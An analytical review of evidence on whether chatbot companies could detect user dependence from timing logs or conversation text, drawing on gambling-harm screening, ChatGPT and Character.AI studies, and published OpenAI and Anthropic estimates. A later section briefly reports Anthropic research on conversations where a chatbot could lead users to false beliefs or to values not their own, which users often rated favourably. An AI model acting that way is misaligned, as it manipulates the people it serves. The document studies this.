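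Finding people before they ask for help poses a further problem. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) lists frequent use of spending limits and earlier self-exclusions among the signs of future self-exclusion. A model that relies on these signs will find people who already know they have a problem and are trying to deal with it. The closest equivalents for a chatbot are deleting an account and switching on a usage limit. Kit has deleted the app twice, so such a model might find Kit, but it would miss a user in the same trouble who had never tried to stop.

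Staff judgements are another convenient target for prediction. *Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling* (Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to reproduce risk ratings by employees of LeoVegas, the operator that funded the study. The AUC was only about 0.61, and the models correctly identified just 4% to 21% of low-risk players, although the paper reports "considerable predictive accuracy" and F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.81. The published rates imply that about 68% of the test group were higher-risk, because staff mostly rated customers who had already raised concern. Flagging everyone would therefore have given an F1 of 0.81, matching the best model.

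### What regulators require, and whether operators act

Regulators in the Netherlands, Great Britain and Denmark require online operators to monitor how customers gamble and to intervene, although the rules differ, as *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) explains. Marionneau and colleagues describe the British regulator's approach. The Gambling Commission has recommended seven kinds of indicator:

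- the amount a customer spends
- patterns of spending
- time spent gambling
- behaviour
- contacts that the customer starts
- use of tools such as deposit limits
- account details

This indicates what operators should monitor, but they must decide what level is excessive. A British court has also ruled that operators owe their customers no duty of care, even though the licence conditions suggest one.

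The Dutch rules are more specific. Operators must monitor signals such as more than six hours of gambling within 24 hours and a failed bank transfer. If a player's net deposits reach 30% of their net monthly income, the operator must block the account for the rest of the month, or until it is plausible that the player can afford the losses, according to the official Dutch document *Ontwerp draagkrachttoets online kansspelen*. New customers start with a deposit limit of €350 a month per operator, or €150 for young adults up to 24, and must speak to the operator before raising it.

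Gambling operators do not always act on the warning signs they record. Marionneau and colleagues cite interviews and similar research in which people with gambling problems said operators let them keep playing without intervening, even when their play was clearly excessive. Possible reasons include weak enforcement, vague guidance and the operators' interest in profit. One software supplier offers operators a single system for sorting customers, which they can use to target help, promotions and efforts to keep customers from leaving. An operator could therefore use the same score to send a player like Marek a warning or a bonus offer.

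The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, looks at what operators did as well as what they detected. In an August 2026 decision on a binding instruction to the operator Hillside, it set out what an operator must consider when choosing an intervention, including the player's age, gambling behaviour, signs of addiction risk and response to any earlier intervention (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). An operator that keeps sending the same email to a player who ignores it would have trouble meeting the last requirement. In a separate study of the notices it receives about problem gamblers, the regulator advised operators to report in time, act at once on serious signals and keep complete files.

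Regulators also need a way to check an operator's own risk scores. In August 2026, the University of Amsterdam's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* announced a public model trained on every bet at 13 Dutch online casinos over two years. The researchers obtained the data under a law that requires casinos to share it for independent research. The regulator can run the model on data from an operator's customers and compare the results with the operator's scores. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so a disagreement would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't show which score was right.

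### Whether contacting flagged players helps

Much less evidence covers what happens after a player is flagged than how to flag one. Marionneau and colleagues found little research on whether duty-of-care policies work. One practical difficulty is reaching the player. LeoVegas staff could not finish reviews of 5,848 customers because they failed to contact them. The company restricted those accounts until the customers responded. This stops the losses on one site, but a determined player can open an account on another.

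*The Efficacy of Three Modalities of Internet-Based Psychotherapy* describes a trial of online therapy for problem gamblers who had not sought treatment. The researchers invited customers of the poker site Winamax to take part when they started a session, and tracked both PGSI scores and account records for 12 weeks. Using both is sensible because players may use their account less while gambling elsewhere. But the participants had accepted an open invitation, so the trial cannot show how people would react to an unexpected message telling them that their own records looked worrying.

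To test whether contacting flagged players reduces their gambling, an operator would have to contact a random half of them and compare them with the rest. The comparison group is needed because a system tends to flag people when their gambling is at its worst, and many will gamble less afterwards whatever the operator does. Suppose flagged players lose an average of €400 in the week of the flag. A month later, those who were sent an email lose €250 a week, and those who weren't lose €260. The email then accounts for €10 of the €150 drop.

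### What carries over to chatbots

Much of the method would work for chatbots. A company could link its logs to volunteers' answers, test the model on users it had not been trained on, and recheck it as the product changed. Like a single gambling operator, it could not see what its users do on other companies' apps.

Gambling logs record how much money a person loses, but chatbot logs contain no comparable measure of harm. Marek's log shows that he lost €200 of his own money in one evening, which is a harm in itself if he could not afford it. To judge whether he could, the operator also needs to know his income, which is why the Dutch rule compares deposits with earnings. Chatbot subscription payments help little, because a contented user like Ruth and a dependent one like Kit would pay the same flat monthly fee.

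The models that predicted PGSI scores used data that included financial information, and they reached AUCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.82. A chatbot company with only timing data would probably do worse.

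## What time and frequency of chatbot use reveal

Timing data are easy to analyse and less intrusive than the text of conversations, so a company would probably try them first. Studies of chatbot users suggest that very heavy use is associated with more signs of dependence, but that ranking people by time spent chatting would miss many of those in difficulty. Only some of these studies use logs, while the rest rely on people's own estimates of how much they chat.

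### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies together, one using OpenAI's own records and the other a randomised trial. They announced the studies in March 2025 in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report the results of both in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

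The first study covered people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on a single day counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of voice users. Because one day of heavy use was enough to qualify, the power users probably included some people who had spent just one afternoon practising a language.

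A language model labelled more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that no employee had to read them. Power users showed every kind of cue more often than the comparison group did, but their emotional use was highly concentrated in a small share of them. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, for most cues, the typical user showed the cue in fewer than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth showed cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Flagging people by message volume would therefore have flagged mostly people with little emotional use.

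The team also surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group saw ChatGPT as a friend. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, so it missed people who never used the site. Its 11 questions were mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and they are not a test for dependence.

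Phang and colleagues then followed the power users for up to three months. For everyone with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that contained a given cue and fitted a straight line through the daily figures. The share stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a small group. They could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives caused the rise, because OpenAI's records contain little about its users. A company could fit the same kind of line to minutes or sessions per day, but would have the same difficulty explaining a rise.

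### The 28-day trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 finished it. Each person received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in exchange for $100. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT (text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one) and one of three tasks. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

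| Outcome | Questionnaire and range | First measured | People who used ChatGPT longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 1–4 | Start | Were lonelier |
| Contact with family and friends | Lubben Social Network Scale, 0–5 | Start | Had less contact |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 1–5 | End of week 1 | Became more dependent |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 1–5 | End of week 1 | Reported more problems |

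On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Participants had to use the chatbot for 140 minutes over the four weeks. Most used it for roughly that long, while a few used it for far longer. The team divided participants by total time into tenths of about 98 people each. In the highest tenths, contact with other people fell, and emotional dependence and problematic use rose, all by statistically significant amounts. This is the most direct evidence that very high chatbot use is associated with dependence, because the researchers estimated the time from account records instead of asking people to remember it.

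Across the whole group, total time correlated only weakly with the change in social contact (−0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation in that change. A screen that used total time to find the 5% of people whose social contact fell most would have an AUC of about 0.63, close to the 0.65 estimated for phone use under the same bell-curve assumptions.

The trial also differs from ordinary app use because participants had to open ChatGPT every day to be paid, so it can't be used to study people who try to stop and fail. More than 1,500 recruits did not finish, and some may have quit because they disliked how much they were using it. Time spent and changes in participants were measured over the same month, so the result doesn't show that heavy use comes before harm. A more direct test of screening would check whether the first week's logs alone predict how people change over the next three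 weeks.

### Why random assignment did not settle the effect of time

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a daily task, but participants decided how long to stay after the first five minutes. Random assignment makes groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody measured. The people in the top tenth for time selected themselves, so they may have differed from the others before the trial began, for example by being between jobs or recently separated.

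This also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Holding time constant, people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people with text, and had fewer signs of problematic use. But the version people are given may affect how much time they spend. If Tomas talks with the engaging voice for 20 minutes a day and Ingrid types for 20 minutes a day, Ingrid stays that long without a friendly voice to keep her there, perhaps because she was lonelier to begin with. Matching the two on time would then make the voice look beneficial even if it had no effect on loneliness.

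The same caution applies to the results for daily tasks. After controlling for time spent, people given personal topics were lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent and less prone to problematic use. These differences were smaller among people who used ChatGPT for longer.

Heavy use could be a useful warning sign even if it only reflects trouble elsewhere in a person's life, so a company can flag heavy users without knowing why they chat so much. The cause matters when the company decides what to do next. A daily limit might help if long hours make people dependent, but if people chat for hours because they are lonely, a limit could take away some comfort without making them less lonely.

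### Why people use Character.AI matters more than how much

The same amount of use can mean different things depending on what a person wants from the chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. All of them had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and 237 of them also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

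Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one that a language model classed as companionship. A single chat was enough to count, though the average donor gave about 20, and some of the chats classed this way were romantic role-play in a story. The study also reports that 47.8% of people who had not named companionship as their main reason had such a chat, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% figure. If about 12% of donors named companionship, the share of all donors with such a chat could be at most 54%.

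Even at the lower figure, many more people use Character.AI for companionship than give companionship as their main reason for using it. A chatbot company therefore can't rely on a sign-up question to find these users. Timing data would not identify them either, because an hour of adventure stories and an hour of heartfelt conversation leave the same record.

Zhang and colleagues found that the relationship between chatbot use and well-being depended on why people used chatbots. They measured intensity of use with the Chatbot Intensity Scale, which covers attachment as well as time, and well-being with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness. Overall, more intensive users reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), but people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than others who used chatbots as intensively (−0.48).

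The study describes the second association as stronger among intensive users, but the coefficients don't show that companionship users felt worse the more they chatted. For people with other motives, well-being rose by 0.30 for each point on the standardised intensity scale. For companionship users the figure was 0.31 lower, or about zero. The gap between the groups widened with intensity because well-being rose only among people with other motives. A company that relied on intensity to screen users would have learned almost nothing about the well-being of its companionship users.

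Willingness to confide was more informative. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, well-being was about 0.30 lower for each additional point on the scale for confiding, while among everyone else it was slightly higher. This measure came from a questionnaire, but the content of conversations would show confiding more directly than timing data could.

These results are less firm than the sample of 1,131 suggests, because only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The extra effects of intensity and disclosure also did not appear when the team identified companionship from people's own descriptions. When the team measured companionship from the donated chats, the extra effect of intensity was not significant, and the team could not estimate the extra effect of disclosure. Well-being is also not a measure of dependence.

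### Who donated their chats

The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* compares the 237 donors with the people who kept their chats private. Donors had used the app for longer, confided in chatbots more, and were more often single. They reported lower well-being. They also used chatbots less intensively, and each point on the intensity scale cut the odds of donating by about 43%. (The supplement's text says that donors were more intensive users, but its table of results and the caption both say the reverse.)

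The donated chats therefore under-represent the heaviest users, who matter most for screening. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for how long people had used the app, their age, gender and relationship status, but not for intensity of use, which was clearly linked to donating. Participants also chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages.

### Heavy users who were doing well

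Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers had no usage logs. People who reported longer sessions scored higher on a scale of problematic chatbot use, adapted from one for problematic internet use (a correlation of 0.30), as did people who reported chatting on more days (0.34).

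A correlation of 0.30 would give an AUC of about 0.68 for finding the top-scoring 5%. If a company had 1,000 such users and flagged the 100 with the longest sessions, about 12 of those flagged would be among the 50 highest scorers, and the other 88 would be false alarms. Results from real logs might be worse, since both measures here are self-reported.

Liu and colleagues then sorted people into seven profiles by their answers. The table shows how many standard deviations each profile's average was from the average for all 404 people.

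| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Frequency | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | 0.68 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | −0.27 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | −0.31 | −0.13 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
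| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | −0.60 | −2.20 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The "fulfilled dependent users" had the longest sessions and chatted most often, yet they were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. Liu and colleagues compare them to committed gamers who benefit from their hobby. But this group also had the highest scores for problematic use, so probably not all of them were as untroubled as Ruth, the retired writer of fantasy serials. Some may have had a good social life and still had trouble controlling their use. Whether flagging them would be a false alarm depends on whether the screening is meant to detect loneliness or loss of control.

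The "lonely moderate users" are a bigger problem for a time-based screen. They scored almost as high on problematic use and were much lonelier, but their sessions were shorter than average. A company that ranked people by session length would put them below the well-adjusted users.

The profiles overlap a great deal. Their silhouette score, which measures how well people fit their own group compared with the nearest other one, was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues also confirmed that the groups differed in usage, loneliness and problematic use, but these were among the characteristics they had set out to sort people by, so some difference was inevitable. The seven profiles are better treated as rough descriptions of how people vary than as types a company could detect.

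### Whether loneliness leads to heavy use

Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, so heavy use could be a result of isolation. The evidence suggests that this happens, but that loneliness affects how people use chatbots more than how much they use them.

In the ChatGPT trial, people with less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. On Character.AI, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and confide in them, but did not use them more intensively. Among the 404 companion users, loneliness correlated only weakly with session length (0.10) and not significantly with frequency of use. After Liu and colleagues controlled for personality, social contact and problematic use, session length no longer predicted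 loneliness.

Initial isolation can't explain the trial's link between long use and falling social contact. People who began with little contact tended to gain some during the month, probably because extreme scores usually move back towards the average. These people also used ChatGPT slightly more, so their gains would have slightly weakened the link. Adjusting for initial contact barely changes the correlation between time spent and change in contact, from −0.217 to about −0.225.

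This leaves events during the month as a possible explanation. Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. She sees fewer people, talks to ChatGPT in the evenings instead, and ends the trial with more logged time and less social contact. Her figures would look the same if using the chatbot had led her to see less of her friends. Both could also happen, each making the other worse.

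Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking about social contact every few days and checking whether use rises before or after contact falls. A better test would be to offer a daily limit to a random subset of willing heavy users and compare them with the rest. The trial's random assignment to an engaging voice can't replace this test, because the voice may affect people through what it says as well as how long they listen.

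Zhang and colleagues' data can also support a more favourable reading of heavy chatbot use than theirs. People with more close friends and relatives had higher well-being, but this link was weaker among intensive chatbot users. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of human relationships. But the result also means that intensive use was most strongly associated with higher well-being among people with few close relationships. Chatbots may have helped these people, or the happier ones among them may simply have chatted more. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish these explanations.

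### Which timing signals a company could try

The table lists signals a company could take from its logs without reading any text. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from social media, and "untested" means none of the studies described so far measured the signal.

| Signal | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Tested on chatbots | Heaviest users in the ChatGPT trial became more dependent |
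| Sessions per day | Tested on chatbots, self-report only | Young adults who chatted several times a day more often called themselves dependent |
| Session length | Tested on chatbots, self-report only | Correlation of 0.30 with problematic use, but weak in Milton and colleagues' survey |
| Share of use by voice | Tested on chatbots, for emotional cues only | Most cues 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text |
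| Night share | Borrowed | AUC of 0.55 to 0.62 |
| Share of the day covered | Borrowed | AUC of about 0.57 on Facebook |
| Time to return after leaving | Borrowed | Separated TikTok users with few symptoms from the rest |
| Failed breaks | Borrowed | 2.6 times as common among problematic Facebook users, but rare |
| Repeated attempts to log in during an outage | Untested | A teenager on Reddit described a panic attack when the site was down |
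| Share of time spent with one character | Untested | Might show that a relationship is becoming exclusive |

The voice signal probably reflects which users choose to speak to the chatbot. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear sign that voice made the users themselves more emotional. Choosing voice over text could still be informative for screening.

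Several of these signals depend on seemingly minor decisions. To count sessions, a company must decide how long a pause has to be to end one. If Kit sends messages at 1.05, 1.20, 2.00 and 2.10 a.m., they count as two sessions under a 30-minute rule and one under a 60-minute rule. The company must calculate night share in the user's local time, or a traveller's afternoon could count as night use. It must also set a minimum amount of use, because someone who opened the app only once in a month, at 2 a.m., would have a night share of 100%.

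Breaks are the hardest to interpret. Ruth doesn't open Character.AI for a week while her grandchildren visit, then returns to four hours a day. Kit deletes the app, lasts five days and reinstalls it. If the company looks only at gaps in use, both have stopped and come back, and Ruth's break is longer. The company could tell them apart by counting a break as failed only when the user first showed an intention to stop, by deleting the account or setting a limit and then overriding it. This would miss people who decide to stop without doing either.

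Total time and share of the day covered would flag Ruth but not Kit, while night share and failed breaks would flag Kit but not Ruth. A company should therefore test the signals separately as well as in combination. It should also use recent records. The ChatGPT survey dates from November 2024 and the donated Character.AI chats end in January 2025, and people may use today's much more capable chatbots differently.

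## What the text of conversations adds

Timing data can show that Kit was chatting at two in the morning, but not what the chat was about. The text of conversations is what most distinguishes a chatbot log from a social media log. A TikTok log lists the videos someone watched, while a Replika log may include a user telling the chatbot that they can't sleep without it. Researchers and companies have begun searching conversations for such statements. They have found that signs of closeness are common and fairly easy to detect, but that users seldom tell a chatbot outright that they can't stop using it.

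### Fourteen behaviours and thirty-five harms

Nguyen and colleagues examined companion conversations message by message. The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, 167 of whom agreed to donate their chats. After excluding people who sent only screenshots, the team had 155 transcripts from 130 people. They then removed 41 transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 114 from 110 people.

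The team drew up two lists from earlier research. One has 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as turning to the AI for comfort or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. The other has 35 harms, ranging from sadness to isolation and divorce. Separate lists allow researchers to check whether the behaviours accompany harm instead of assuming that they do. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI. For example, hurt feelings because the chatbot had turned cold would count, but grief over a dead parent would not.

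Three to five annotators read each transcript and labelled the user's messages in the context of the conversation. They worked independently, then reviewed each other's labels, and the team kept the labels that a majority supported. Agreement before the review was fairly good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

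At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in 9.8% of the 12,726 user messages. Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 transcripts with an overreliance behaviour contained no visible harm.

The behaviours were also unevenly spread. Five transcripts contained 61% of all the labelled messages, while the median among the 72 was four messages. A screen that flagged any occurrence would therefore flag most companion users, and one that required dozens would flag only a few. Counting labelled messages is unfair to people who write a lot, but if the screen used the share of messages instead, one confiding message in a chat of two would score 50%.

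### Behaviours that most companion users show

The table gives eight of the 14 behaviours. The last column shows how well the best automatic detector found each one.

| Behaviour | Times labelled | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
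| Letting it judge feelings or personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less need to talk to people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two behaviours, sharing private life and treating the AI as a companion, account for 62% of all the labels. Telling the AI that one's parents have been fighting counts as the first, and calling it a friend counts as the second. Companion apps are made for both behaviours, and Desmond, who confides in his Replika, would receive both labels most evenings.

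Nguyen and colleagues accept that no single behaviour establishes overreliance. They suggest that treating the AI as a companion is more informative when it recurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. This is plausible, but 12 transcripts with harms are too few to test which combinations matter. The 63.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many companion users are overreliant.

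The list of harms is also flawed because its most common entry, negative emotions, can include annoyance at a bad reply. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and the app responded by asking his name. His distress is hardly evidence of dependence, though it is evidence of a poor product.

The second most common harm was dependency, which is defined almost the same way as the behaviour of depending on the AI for emotional support. The two occurred together 11 times, more often than that behaviour occurred with any other harm. A message could easily be given both labels for the same reason, so the overlap is only weak evidence that emotional dependence leads to harm.

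### How well language models found the behaviours

For each behaviour, the team gave a language model a definition, decision rules and one message to judge, with up to five messages on either side for context. The model answered yes or no. In some runs it also received seven worked examples. The team ran three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, locally so that no intimate conversation went to an outside provider.

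Each test set had four non-examples for every true example, and half of the non-examples showed some other overreliance behaviour, which made them harder to rule out. To pass, a detector needed an F1 of at least 0.70 for the behaviour and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of at least 0.80. At least one detector passed for 12 of the 14 behaviours.

This result is promising, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The team tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting for each behaviour, and reported the best one on the same examples. There were only seven examples of "feeling less alone", for which GLM scored 1.00 in some settings while Kimi scored 0 in all of them. Precision would also fall in ordinary logs, where most of these behaviours are much rarer than one message in five.

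The tests also compared the models with annotators who had read the same text. A model that passes can apply the label roughly as those annotators did, but that doesn't show that the label identifies people a clinician would consider dependent.

Every detector missed every example of the two behaviours closest to addiction. One is compulsive return, in which users struggle to cut down and repeatedly go back, a pattern that resembles relapse. The other is feeling less need to talk to people, which comes close to displacing human relationships. There was only one example of the first and five of the second, so we can infer very little about whether a model could learn to recognise them.

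Their rarity matters more to a screening programme. Both labels depend on the user telling the chatbot about the problem, which few people may think to do. Many of the donated histories were also too short to contain a relapse. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the median history covered about two and a half hours, spread over two sessions. A company holds years of records, so it might find many more examples than the researchers could.

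### Role-play

In an invented example, Kit reinstalls the app and then types, at half past one in the morning, "I haven't slept since you left. You're the only one I can talk to." That message is about as strong a sign of dependence as text can offer. But Ruth might type the same words in her fantasy serial, where a banished queen is speaking to her brother's ghost. A detector that reads only five messages on either side could easily miss the difference, because Ruth may have set the scene three hundred messages earlier.

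Nguyen and colleagues sorted the transcripts by hand and removed 41 of them, or 26% of the total. A company with millions of users would need software to do this, and a mistake at this step would affect every later detector.

Even sorting by hand left some fiction in the data, because it removed only transcripts that were entirely role-play. Of the 12 transcripts with harms, one centred on a fictional breakup with an "ex" and another on an imagined flirtation. In a further case, a user who asked the AI about its "life as a spy" was labelled as treating it as a genuine companion, but may equally have been playing a game.

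In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. Their classifier rated a group of users as moderately vulnerable because they were writing stories about characters who self-harmed or felt suicidal. Two people in that group briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma, so excluding all stories would have missed them. Another classifier, meant to find people who treated Claude as their master, also flagged people who made Claude call *them* master.

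Removing role-play would also exclude people who can't stop role-playing, the most common type in Shen and colleagues' Reddit study. Timing data would be better for finding them, since writing until four in the morning looks the same in a log whatever the plot.

### OpenAI's estimate

Companies can run classifiers over far more conversations than researchers can collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer, a technology newsletter, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

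It is not clear whether this figure would include Desmond. OpenAI's guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. That is close to dependence as defined here, but the published estimate mentions only "potentially" heightened attachment.

OpenAI does not report the sensitivity or precision of the classifier behind the estimate, though it accepts that there will be some false positives. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those users would make up two thirds of the 0.15%.

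The post also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They weren't judging whether users were too reliant, so their agreement doesn't validate the estimate. The "emotional reliance" score in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which rose from 0.507 to 0.976 after an update, also evaluates replies. It measures how often the model followed OpenAI's policy in difficult test conversations, and a high score doesn't mean that dependent users can be identified.

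A weekly count of attached users also doesn't track how one person changes. OpenAI has said that risk is hard to recognise when the signals are spread across many messages, but its work on this problem has focused on self-harm and harm to others.

### Anthropic's estimate

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Two of these scales relate to dependence. The table combines the study's definitions with the rates Anthropic published.

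| Severity | Reliance or dependency | Attachment | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking, or some discomfort without the AI | Pleasant routines, with self-worth intact | About 1 in 150 for each |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning, and distress when the AI is unavailable | The AI takes the place of relationships | 1 in 450 to 500 for each |
| Severe | Unable to function without the AI | Sense of identity bound up with the AI | 1 in 2,500 for reliance, 1 in 1,200 for attachment |

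Separate scales are more useful than a single figure for emotional attachment, because Desmond might score on attachment but hardly at all on reliance. The definition of moderate reliance also includes trouble functioning, which most of the behaviours described by Nguyen and colleagues do not involve.

In the conversations rated severe for reliance, people seemed dependent on Claude. They consulted it about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first, over 40 to 300 or more exchanges. They worried about message limits, and some kept coming back after saying they meant to manage on their own. Compulsive use, which Nguyen and colleagues found once, was common among the 3,850 Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance. So loss of control can be detected in text, at least when a company has enough conversations. However, these descriptions are a language model's summaries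 of groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the transcripts.

Anthropic's rates count conversations, whereas OpenAI's main figure counts people. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each in a week. At a rate of 1 in 2,500, four of the 10,000 conversations would show severe reliance. Those four could come from four people or from one. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so its rates can't be converted into a share of users.

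The check on the ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial filter wrongly excluded just over a tenth of the conversations that should have gone to the second model.

The study's main subject was disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Disempowerment differs from dependence, since one conversation can persuade a person of a conspiracy theory without any habit forming. But conversations rated higher for reliance showed potential for disempowerment more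 often.

Two of the findings on disempowerment are useful for screening. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, so a company with a general-purpose assistant could narrow its search by topic. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that took good ratings as a sign of healthy use would probably miss some of the people it wanted to find.

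### Addiction signs in posts about chatbots

Research on Reddit posts suggests that a search for romantic language would miss a good deal of unhealthy dependence. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of people interacting with an AI companion from 248,830 posts in seven communities about these chatbots. They sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach and guardian, and used Griffiths's six components of addiction to infer signs of it from what each person had written.

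Mood modification was common with AI romantic partners (38%). Disruption of daily life, the team's version of "conflict" in Griffiths's model, was more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder leave out mood modification and require harm to daily life, so by that standard the coaches are the greater concern. The Claude users who asked what to do before almost every action also fit this pattern.

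The result calls for caution because the team redefined tolerance, one of the six labels, as "attachment to chatbot". A post about loving a chatbot could therefore count as a sign of addiction even if its writer used the chatbot no more than before. The sample is also skewed. More than 60% of the posts came from the Replika community, and the team took only popular posts, which may be more dramatic, from the much larger Character.AI community.

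The main difficulty for a company is that Agarwal and colleagues read what people wrote about their chatbots, not what they wrote to them. One person told a Reddit community of feeling anxious when away from an AI boyfriend, and bad while chatting with him because he wasn't real. Someone might well tell strangers this but never tell the chatbot. The study is therefore more useful for deciding which kinds of user to interview than for predicting which sentences a classifier would find in a log.

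### What text adds to timing data

Text adds the most information where timing data are ambiguous. For example, anyone who reads a few messages can usually tell an hour of adventure stories from an hour of confiding in the chatbot.

| Evidence of dependence | Timing data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why the person uses the chatbot | No | Usually |
| Wanting to stop | Only if they delete the app or set a limit | If they mention it |
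| Failing to stop | Yes, on the same account | If they mention it |
| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Perhaps, from repeated attempts to log in | If they mention it |
| Lost sleep | Late sessions are a hint | If they mention it |
| Trouble with friends, school or work | No | If they mention it |

Message text and session times could also be used together to identify failed attempts to stop. Suppose Kit types on Sunday night, "this is the last time, I've got school," and the log then shows sessions after one in the morning on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. The session times show that Kit did not carry out the intention stated in the message. Ruth's week away would not count as an attempt to stop, because she never said that she wanted to give the app up.

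A rule like this would need testing. People say "last one, then bed" without meaning much by it, so a company might require several broken resolutions before flagging a user. Text would probably help to find dependent people, given how weak the timing signals are, but none of the studies of conversation text measured how much it improves on timing data. No study compared its labels with clinical interviews of the same users either. Reading messages is also far more intrusive than counting sessions, so the improvement would have to be large enough to justify the intrusion.

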